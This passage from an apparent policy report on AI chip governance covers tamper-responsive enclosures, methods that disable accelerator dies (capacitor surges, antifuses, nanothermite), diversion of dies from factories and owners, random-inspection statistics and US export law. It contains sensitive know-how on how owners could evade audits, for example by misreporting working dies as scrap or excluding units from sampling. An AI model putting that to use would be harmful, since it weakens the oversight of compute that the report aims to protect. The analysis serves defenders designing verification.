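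A mesh circuit that draws an average of 50 microamperes would use about 2.2 ampere-hours over five years, which one AA-size lithium cell can supply. A radio system that draws 10 milliamperes would drain the same cell in about nine days. These currents are assumptions, but they suggest that an accelerator in storage or transit could rely on a mesh for much longer than on continuous radio sensing.

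An enclosure PUF needs no battery. At startup, a circuit derives the key from electrical properties of the mesh in the wall, so the circuit cannot recover the key if someone damaged the wall while the power was off. Petrie and Aarne say that generating the key might take seconds, compared with about a millisecond for active sensing. An attacker could therefore act between two PUF measurements, so they suggest combining the PUF with active sensing.

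The key is also exposed briefly whenever the circuit generates it, because it passes through wires and registers that an attacker might probe. A PUF that can produce many different keys does not fully solve this, because decrypting data requires the same key each time. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that reaching those wires would destroy the PUF. The PUF's error correction could also hide a sufficiently small hole in the enclosure.

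Without a battery, however, an enclosure PUF cannot disable an unsecured die when someone opens the enclosure with the power off. Opening it destroys the PUF key, but the die stays intact and the person can remove it.

### Erasing keys and disabling the die

Most tamper-responsive products protect secrets. Erasing a key takes little time or energy, makes encrypted weights unreadable, and stops a guarantee processor from signing false receipts. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware*, a 2019 review of ways to hide circuit designs, describes an IBM coprocessor whose shell can signal the processor to wipe its data and burn fuses. The review notes that this can protect the keys but does not stop an attacker from reaching the circuit.

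*CODIC* (2021) proposes a small change to ordinary computer memory that makes it destroy its contents as soon as power returns, before anyone can read them. This requires no battery, but its security depends on the circuit that detects the return of power. The memory works normally afterwards, so both an honest owner and someone who wanted only the hardware can still use it.

An unsecured die doesn't use the guarantee processor's keys, so it computes just as well after they are erased. Its new owner loses the protected model and perhaps a copy of the firmware. Erasing the keys does help against covert adversaries, because an accelerator without its keys can no longer prove that it is intact. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one.

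To stop an overt adversary, the response to opening the enclosure has to disable the die permanently. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially to protect model weights. That would pay for better sensors, but a company protecting its weights has little reason to want an enclosure that destroys its own accelerators.

### Three ways to disable a die

Petrie and Aarne describe three methods, without giving success rates for any of them.

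| Method | Change to the die | Change to the package or board | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharging capacitors into the die | None | Capacitors and switches inside the enclosure | How much of the die the surge destroys |
| Setting antifuses | Antifuses and blocking circuits throughout the die | Capacitors close to the die | Whether attackers could repair the antifuses cheaply |
| Igniting nanothermite | None to its circuits | Reactive material on the die's surface | Safety, and whether the heat reliably ruins the die |

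#### Capacitors

Capacitors suit existing dies best. They charge during normal operation and discharge into critical parts of the die if someone opens the enclosure. The capacitors that smooth the die's power supply get in the way, because they absorb part of the surge. If they total 10 millifarads, as in the earlier example, and the power is off, connecting a capacitor of C farads charged to V volts raises the supply to

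V(final) = CV/(C + 0.01)

Raising the core to 5 volts, several times its normal voltage, would take a 1.1-millifarad capacitor charged to 50 volts. The capacitor would store about 1.4 joules and fit easily on a board.

The surge's effect inside the die is harder to predict. Protective circuits may divert some of the current. A thin connection in the package may also burn out first, cutting off the rest of the die before the surge damages it and leaving circuits that someone could use after a repair. A die that had lost only a third of its cores would still be worth stealing. A manufacturer could test the response by triggering it on a few hundred dies and checking what still works in each. It would matter little if one die in 300 survived, but 100 survivors would be too many.

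#### Antifuses

Petrie and colleagues propose putting thousands or millions of one-time programmable bits across the accelerator, and altering components such as the multipliers so that they stop working once the bits are set. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy. Petrie and colleagues favor antifuses for the bits because an attacker cannot reset them by depositing electrons. An antifuse starts as a gap in a circuit and becomes a permanent connection when a high voltage is applied. They suggest placing the antifuses far from the surface of the chip, and leave open whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool that edits circuits at microscopic scale, could repair them quickly.

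More antifuses make repair harder but take longer to set. Suppose each one needs a milliampere for 10 microseconds. Setting a million at once would need 1,000 amperes. Setting them in groups of 1,000 would need only one ampere but take 10 milliseconds, twice the time available in the faster of the two attacks above. With 10,000 antifuses, the same current would set them all in 0.1 milliseconds.

Antifuses can't protect dies that already exist, but they need no key, cipher or random number generator, so a small new die with no room for a signature check might have room for a few hundred of them. However, a die with antifuses keeps working unless the tamper response succeeds, whereas a die that waits for a signature stays off if the guarantee processor fails or is missing. A die with antifuses also works if someone steals it before the enclosure is fitted.

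#### Reactive material

Nanothermite releases intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Petrie and colleagues would add it during packaging, a step that could be introduced late in a product's design. They note that a burned die is unambiguously disabled, and that the damage may also make its design harder to copy. The cooling system could make this method less effective by drawing heat out of the die quickly. An accelerator already in its package would be difficult to retrofit.

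Other destructive methods need a special die. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* cites a process that embeds channels of a reactive compound in the silicon. In 2015, the Xerox research center PARC demonstrated a chip on stressed glass that shattered when triggered by a small heater. The demonstration does not show that an ordinary accelerator can destroy itself on command.

### Analog and photonic dies

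Whether an analog die is easier to disable depends on its supporting circuits. On a chip like HERMES, where the converters are on the die, a surge that destroyed them would make the memory grids unusable. But older manufacturing processes often use transistors that tolerate higher voltages, so the surge would have to be stronger.

The response also has to erase any weights that the die keeps when the power is off. Erasing phase-change memory could be quick, because one strong pulse per cell would do, with no write-and-check loop. At an assumed 100 picojoules per cell, wiping HERMES's 4.2 million weights would take about 0.4 millijoules, plus whatever the circuits delivering the pulses consume. Erasing the weights would protect the model but would not disable the die.

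A passive photonic die has no transistors for a surge to destroy. Its heaters can burn out, which would leave their phases fixed at random values and the mesh unable to apply a chosen matrix. But the 128-channel mesh discussed earlier has 16,256 heaters, each with its own voltage, and a surge on one power line would not necessarily reach them all. Destroying the control die would be simpler, because the optical parts are of little use without that custom chip. If the drivers are instead separate parts on the board, destroying them achieves little, and the response has to damage the optics directly, perhaps with reactive material over the waveguides.

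Breaking the fiber connections would be a weaker way to disable the die, because someone could attach new fibers unless the tamper response also damaged the places where light enters the die.

### How strong enclosures are

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Its highest physical security rating, level 4, requires an envelope that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the secrets inside. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public breaks of these devices, though the makers disclose little about how the protection works.

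In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, two researchers at Cambridge, extracted keys from an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, through a flaw in its software. They did not open the enclosure, so the attack is a reason to worry about the guarantee processor's software but is little evidence of how well its enclosure would resist tampering.

Evidence from these devices only partly applies to accelerators. The standard requires them to erase secrets, so passing it does not show that an enclosure can ruin a die in time. Petrie and colleagues add that GPUs produce much more heat, enough to upset the calibration of tamper sensors, and may have more numerous or delicate connections. They suggest a modified certification for accelerators.

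Views about the strongest attackers have become slightly more pessimistic. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, but found the cost per device difficult to estimate. That cost matters more than whether a break is possible at all. Let e be the cost of opening one enclosure and p the share of dies that survive the opening. The earlier formula for the cost of a working accelerator becomes

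C = (V + r + e)/(py) + b + F/n

The table uses the original values for 10,000 units, including the $20,000 die and the 90% yield from removal.

| Dies that survive the opening | Cost each if opening is free | Cost each if opening costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25,760 | $36,870 |
| 60% | $40,790 | $59,310 |
| 30% | $78,390 | $115,420 |
| 10% | $228,760 | $339,870 |

An enclosure that ruined 40% of dies when opened would be just enough to deter a buyer willing to pay twice the value of the die, even if opening it cost nothing. One that ruined 90% would probably deter almost anyone who could get accelerators another way.

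But p is unlikely to stay constant. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* warns that attackers often have more than one copy of a chip, and cites a successful attack on a security chip with strong tamper resistance. If an attacker ruined 500 dies while learning and then saved 95% of the rest, the lost dies would add $1,000 to the cost of each of 10,000 accelerators, bringing the total to about $27,900 each. A test that measures only how often a first attempt fails would make an enclosure look much stronger than it is. Varying the sensor layout from unit to unit would make the attacker's experience less useful.

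TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and jonathan h writes in a recruitment post on LessWrong that its product prevents nanometer-scale modifications to AI chips. The stated aims are to protect data, model weights and on-chip governance mechanisms, though an unsecured die has no governance mechanisms of its own. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that adapting one from existing methods, ideally with testing by outside attackers, would take 2 to 10 person-years. They would treat an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state as a separate project, possibly for governments with access to classified research.

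### False alarms and maintenance

A false alarm that erases keys costs the owner some downtime. One that disables the die costs an accelerator. If an enclosure has m sensors, any of which can trigger the response, and each gives a false alarm in a given year with probability f, the chance of losing the accelerator that year is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If each of an accelerator's 20 sensors has a 0.01% chance per year of wrongly disabling the die, the combined chance is about 0.2%. A fleet of 16,000 accelerators would then lose 32 dies a year, worth $640,000 at $20,000 each. Over four years, that is 0.8% of the hardware's value. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne regard a cost increase of 1 to 2% as acceptable in typical cases and 5% if regulations require it, so this rate would be tolerable, but one ten times higher would not.

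Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most false alarms if their errors were independent, but a cooling failure could affect many sensors at once. The requirement would also let an attacker open the enclosure undetected with one sensor still working. Alternatively, the enclosure could respond in stages, with the guarantee processor cutting the power until an inspector came if the signal was weak, and the die being destroyed only if it was strong. An attacker would try to keep the signal weak, so the threshold for destroying the die would still have to be low enough to catch a real opening.

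Hardware faults are much more common than this assumed false alarm rate. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. That is at most about 363 hardware faults, or 0.15 per accelerator per year. At that rate, an enclosure holding one accelerator would have a fault about every six and a half years, and one holding a rack of 72 would have about 11 a year. Restarting fixes some faults, so fewer would require opening the enclosure.

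Small enclosures therefore make maintenance easier. Petrie and colleagues expect owners could replace a faulty accelerator and its enclosure together, much as they replace accelerators now. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but owners would need spare accelerators inside to take over from failed ones. Petrie and Aarne think using spares is simpler in Nvidia's racks, where 72 accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid-like networks, where one failed device complicates routing.

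The manufacturer also has to allow for repairs. If a technician can switch off the disabling mechanism to replace a faulty board, anyone who obtains that authority can remove a working unsecured die. Without a way to switch it off, the owner loses the whole accelerator when a voltage regulator breaks. The manufacturer could give this authority only to a few guarded repair centers, which would have to account for every die they received.

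Destructive parts also complicate transport and disposal. Petrie and colleagues prefer methods that introduce no significant new hazards, and warn that poorly designed nanothermite could be unsafe. A capacitor storing a few joules is easier to manage, though workers would still need a way to discharge it safely at the end of the accelerator's life.

### The risk of mass sabotage

Devices that can each destroy one accelerator could be used as a weapon if someone can trigger thousands of them at once. *Mitigating Hardware Cyber-Security Risks in Error Correcting Decoders* (2015) makes the same point about malicious circuits hidden in chips, which could act on a direct command, on a pattern in the input or at a preset time. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing the hardware might add a back door for sabotage. A country might refuse to install accelerators it had bought from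 a rival if they contained devices that could destroy the accelerators.

The main reply is the self-contained response system described earlier, which nobody could trigger remotely. Buyers would have to verify that it really is separate, which would be easier for some of the three methods than for others. Inspectors can trace the wiring of capacitors on a board, but antifuse circuits are inside the die. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no known technique can image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so cutting open a sample would not verify the others.

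A self-contained system can still be set off by its surroundings. Petrie and colleagues say that designers should make the sensors resistant to attacks that could set off many at once, particularly sensors that react to radio waves, radiation or heat. Accidents could have the same effect. If all the batteries in a data center came from one batch, they might fail within months of each other, and each failure would trigger the response. A long power cut could drain them all together. Low-battery warnings and replaceable batteries outside the enclosure would reduce this risk, but a dead battery would still have to trigger the response, because otherwise an attacker could disable the system by removing the battery.

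Some verification schemes put nothing destructive beside the accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of a data center that records short digests of all outgoing traffic. Inspectors would choose digests at random, and the owner would have to reproduce the corresponding work in a separate facility. For 100,000 GPUs, the hard drives to store a year of traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. A fault in this device would not destroy any accelerators, but the device covers only the work of the monitored cluster. A die moved to another building sends no traffic through it.

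## Finding dies that are missing or were never enclosed

An enclosure protects a die only while the die is inside it. Before assembly, an unsecured die passes through several factories and warehouses as a loose part, and anyone who diverts it there gets a working accelerator without breaking a seal. Later, an owner can keep a die by reporting its unit as failed or lost. The only defense against either is to keep track of how many dies exist and where each one is.

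### From wafer to scrap

Factories make dies on round silicon wafers, printing each layer of circuits through a patterned plate called a mask. A wafer of diameter d holds roughly this many dies of area A:

πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 63 dies of 820 square millimeters, or about 1,320 of 50 square millimeters. The factory's layout gives the exact number. An auditor who knows how many wafers the factory processed can work out how many dies it printed, and each of them should be in a finished unit, in stock, or in scrap.

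The easiest way to hide a working die is to report it as scrap. If a factory processes 1,000 wafers of the larger dies and reports that 60% of the dies work when 65% do, it can hide 3,150 working dies, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Dies that really fail their tests can also be useful. They may run too slowly, use too much power or have a few bad cores, and a buyer who cannot get accelerators any other way might accept all three faults. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects and watch them being destroyed.

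| Stage | How a working die can go missing | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | The factory runs extra wafers off the books | Blank wafers in, finished wafers out |
| Testing and cutting | Staff record working dies as rejects | Every position on each wafer |
| Packaging | The packaging company reports working dies as broken | Dies in, packages out, broken dies |
| Board assembly | Someone sells packages before they reach an enclosure | Packages in, sealed units out |
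| Shipping and storage | Thieves take units or spares | Serial numbers and seals at both ends |
| Use | The owner removes dies or reports units as lost | Random checks against a registry |
| Repair and scrap | The owner reports working units as failed | Failed units in, destroyed dies out |

The middle of this table is necessary because the guarantee processor is separate from the die. The two come from different production lines, so a diverted die is never paired with a processor. Petrie and Aarne point out that the accelerator and the guarantee processor could instead share a mask. The factory would then print the security circuits on every die, including rejects and those on extra wafers, so a diverted die would have them too. This helps only if the die stays locked until someone authorizes it. A dishonest factory could also make a second set of masks without the security circuits, though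 for a large chip this would be expensive and conspicuous.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third flexHEG report, has the most detailed plan for overseeing production. An international body would watch the factories through cameras and resident staff, send chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and ship parts in tamper-evident packaging. Some manufacturing machines might need the body's authorization to produce any design other than the approved one. Each customer would receive a random selection of finished devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a batch they had sabotaged. Many of these precautions are mainly for the guarantee processor, which has to be free of back doors. An accelerator die without on-chip security needs equally close attention, because it is the part worth stealing.

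Missing or unenclosed dies are easier to find if they are leading chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and suggest also tracking the specialized lithography machines these facilities need. Many analog and photonic dies use older processes, which don't need those machines and which far more factories can run. A regulator could still track a startup's known product, since a startup usually has one or two manufacturers, but would have more trouble noticing a new product.

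An owner could collect dies from failed units. At the hardware fault rate in Meta's training of Llama 3, an owner of 16,000 accelerators would have up to about 2,450 faults a year. If the owner could declare a tenth of those units beyond repair and keep them, it would collect up to about 245 dies a year, some of them working. Aarne and Petrie would therefore send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Spares, like installed units, need a registry entry, a seal and an occasional visit.

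### Registries, seals and cameras

A chip registry lists each accelerator with its owner and usually its location. To be useful, it needs an identifier that nobody can move to another chip. Harack and colleagues suggest a private key in the hardware, which an unsecured die does not have, but they also mention a much simpler method using adhesive glitter and photographs. Glitter sets in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce. An inspector spreads it across the joint between a package and its board and photographs the pattern, which anyone who later lifts the package will disturb. The same method works on the joints of an enclosure. It requires nothing from the die, but someone has to visit the unit to compare it with the photograph.

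The registry would also have to include accelerators sold before it existed. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, after which owners might return some of the chips for retrofitting. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies hold most data-center AI chips. This argument is weaker for startups' products, some of which go into cameras and laptops.

Tamper-resistant cameras can monitor the racks between visits, provided the video does not reveal what the accelerators are computing. Aarne and Petrie also propose that each device log when it is on and off, and that owners be required to explain the gaps. The guarantee processor would have to keep this log for an unsecured die. A large cluster has thousands of faults a year, which would cause many innocent gaps, so the log would mostly help inspectors choose which units to open.

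Remote location checks are less useful. In the usual scheme, a chip answers an encrypted challenge, and its reply time limits how far away it can be. An unsecured die cannot sign the answer. A guarantee processor could sign it, but that would locate only the processor, even if the die had been removed.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) doubts that seals, cameras or PUFs can give full assurance against a highly capable state any time soon. Cankaya treats them as helpful layers and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will also monitor the hardware while it is in use.

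### What random checks can find

Inspectors cannot examine every accelerator often. Harack and colleagues point out that millions of AI chips already exist and that even one detailed inspection of a single data center might be a substantial task. Random checks need far fewer visits. If a share p of N units is missing or altered, and an inspector checks n units chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

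P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each check misses with probability 1 − p, and the owner escapes detection only if all n checks miss, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 checks, 95.1% for 300, and 99.996% for 1,000. The formula assumes that n is small compared with N. For 300 checks among 16,000 units, the exact figure is 95.2%.

An attacker needs a certain number of dies, and that number is a smaller share of a larger stock. A larger stock therefore requires more random checks, even though the total number of units does not appear in the formula. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing die.

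| Registered units | If 2,048 are missing | If 100 are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 22 | 480 |
| 1 million | 1,460 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 14,600 | 300,000 |

An inspector who can check 50 units a day would need 29 working days for 1,460 checks, but about 80 years to check all 1 million units. Random checks can therefore catch someone collecting enough dies for a large training run, but not someone who wants only a hundred dies to run a trained model in secret. The checks can also be spread over time, at 25 a month for a total of 300 a year, because a die that stays missing can be selected in any round.

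The formula also assumes that a check never overlooks an altered unit. If the attacker replaces dies with convincing duds and inspectors recognize only half of them, p halves, and the chance that 300 checks find at least one altered unit drops from 95% to 78%.

#### When the owner limits the choice

Suppose that 160 of an owner's 16,000 units have lost their dies. If inspectors can check any unit, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty unit. But the owner may be allowed to exclude units that are under repair, in transit or in a sensitive building. If it excludes 80 of the empty units, 300 random checks among the rest have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the other 80. If it can exclude 160 units, only 1% of the total, it can exclude every empty one, and the inspectors will find none no matter how many of the remaining units they check.

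Advance notice has a similar effect because it gives the owner time to borrow units from another site. Inspectors should therefore choose serial numbers from the registry, not units from the racks, and ask at short notice to see the matching units. A unit the owner cannot produce should count as missing until it turns up. Inspecting several sites on the same day would prevent the owner from showing the same unit twice.

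Even a perfect sample covers only the units in the registry. If someone diverts 3,150 dies at the factory, those dies are not among the N units, so checks at data centers will never reveal them and the production count has to. Aarne and Petrie's suggestion of testing one in every thousand finished devices has the same limitation. They calculate a 63% chance that it would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices (a footnote mislabels this as the chance that none is sampled), but a die that never became a finished device is not in the batch.

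### Verification for hardware that nobody trusts

Some verification plans assume that rival states will never trust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to check what a data center has computed. Both use cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. If the owner later shows the data, anyone can confirm that it matches the commitment. Both methods also need a neutral data center that the rivals build and guard together, where software can examine the data without either side reading it.

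The first approach relies on confidential computing in the accelerators, so it does not work with unsecured dies. The second requires no security on the die. Trusted network equipment makes the commitments about everything that passes through it, and enclosures prevent the accelerators from communicating any other way. Harack and colleagues think that off-chip devices of this kind might take as little as several months of focused work to deploy, whereas new on-chip mechanisms would take years. They also say many questions remain about how difficult and costly the second approach would be at scale.

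Cankaya's design puts a tap on the network link of each group of accelerators. The tap records digests of the traffic, like the data center device described earlier, and the other state can challenge the owner to account for random samples. The other state receives only the digests. The owner supplies the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the facility. At least three systems there, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, rerun the work. If their outputs match, they release a brief result, such as confirmation that the work followed the rules.

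The accelerators and most of the checking equipment can be entirely untrusted, because no single system determines the result. For running models, each tapped group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators. Training needs larger groups or much faster taps, because the accelerators exchange so much data. Cankaya expects that, to be acceptable, the system would have to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the hardware it monitors costs.

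An optional part of the design could help find missing dies. Inspectors fill an accelerator's memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then ask for pieces of it and time the answers. An empty package could not answer, and a slower substitute would take longer. Inspectors could also give every accelerator a large calculation with a deadline. They would have to test all the units at once, or one working die could answer for several. Cankaya notes that nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

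These tests need no secret on the die, because they measure what the hardware can do instead of authenticating it. But they cover only hardware connected to the test, so a network tap cannot replace a count at the factory. The MIRI paper assumes that the accelerators are already in a monitored facility and can communicate only through the tapped link. It leaves secure installation out of scope and says that a full design must also protect each earlier stage of the hardware's life.

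### Owners who hide and owners who do not

Random checks work well against covert adversaries, who have to escape every check. Cankaya, following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, says that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. If 2,048 extra dies are worth $50 million to a company and the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty of about $53 million is enough. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million.

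The inspectors also have to distinguish deliberate removal from ordinary losses. An owner who honestly cannot find 0.1% of 16,000 units has lost 16, and 300 checks would include at least one of those about 26% of the time. Punishing an owner for the first missing unit would therefore be unfair, but ignoring it would give cheats an excuse. If inspectors instead made 1,000 checks and investigated only when four or more units were missing, they would investigate the honest owner about 2% of the time and an owner who had removed 1% of the dies about 99% of the time. Cankaya recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how an investigation should proceed.

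If a covert adversary gets dies out of the system, they will be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart observe that AI chips are difficult to distinguish from other computers at a distance. They think that looking for secret data centers might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that tracking the chips is more reliable. A couple of thousand dies in an ordinary commercial building could easily escape notice. Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies could also watch for front companies and for AI researchers who suddenly change their behavior.

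An overt adversary can expel the inspectors and keep every die in the country, including the enclosed ones if their tamper response fails. Seals and registries cannot prevent this, but they give other states a recent estimate of how many dies the adversary has, which would help them decide how to respond. They also give early warning if the adversary starts refusing visits. Other states get more protection by limiting how many unsecured dies they deliver, or by keeping the dies in data centers outside the adversary's country and selling only the use of them, because the adversary then has fewer to seize.

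### US law in December 2026

US law does not yet require anyone to keep such a count. Export rules control advanced AI chips under a category called 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Ansari notes that these rules depend on authorities being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but give them no means of doing either. *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, clarified that sales in third countries such as Malaysia need a license, but that experts still considered the measures against front companies inadequate.

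An analog or photonic chip's status under 3A090 depends first on its speed. Under the October 2023 revision, a chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800, but chips that score at least 1,600 can also qualify if their performance is high enough for their area. An H100 scores about 15,800. FuriosaAI's RNGD, a digital chip, scores 4,096, so its status depends on its area. Mythic's M1 scores 200, and Lightmatter's processor scores about 1,050 even if its operations count as 16-bit, so both are well below the thresholds. EnCharge AI's workstation card would score about 8,000 as a whole, but each of its four chips would score only about 2,000.

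The status of a faster analog or photonic chip is less clear. The original rule of October 2022 explicitly included analog computing units. The 2023 revision refers to chips with "one or more digital processing units", although its list of examples includes in-memory processors. An analog chip with digital logic on the same die could meet that description, but it is uncertain whether its analog multiplications would count toward the score. A passive photonic die has no digital processing units, so it falls outside a literal reading of the definition, but a package that also contains a digital control die might fall within it. To cover removable dies, a regulator would do better to base the threshold on the number of multiplications a die can perform, regardless of the physical process.

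The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would add some tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. The bill as introduced defined covered chips mainly by existing export categories, so it would have the same uncertainty about analog and photonic designs.

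An unsecured die could comply with some versions of this tracking requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. Only location signals would need electronics that can prove which chip is responding. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

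The quoted text allows "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that this does not require random or short-notice visits, and the sampling figures support the objection. The bill also concerns exports and illegal diversion to particular countries, so an owner in the United States who removed dies from their enclosures would not violate it. Apparently, neither would a foreign owner who did so without moving the dies somewhere prohibited.

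Senators have considered adding this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defense bill. In early December 2026, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive testified at a Senate hearing, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the export-control measures (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).
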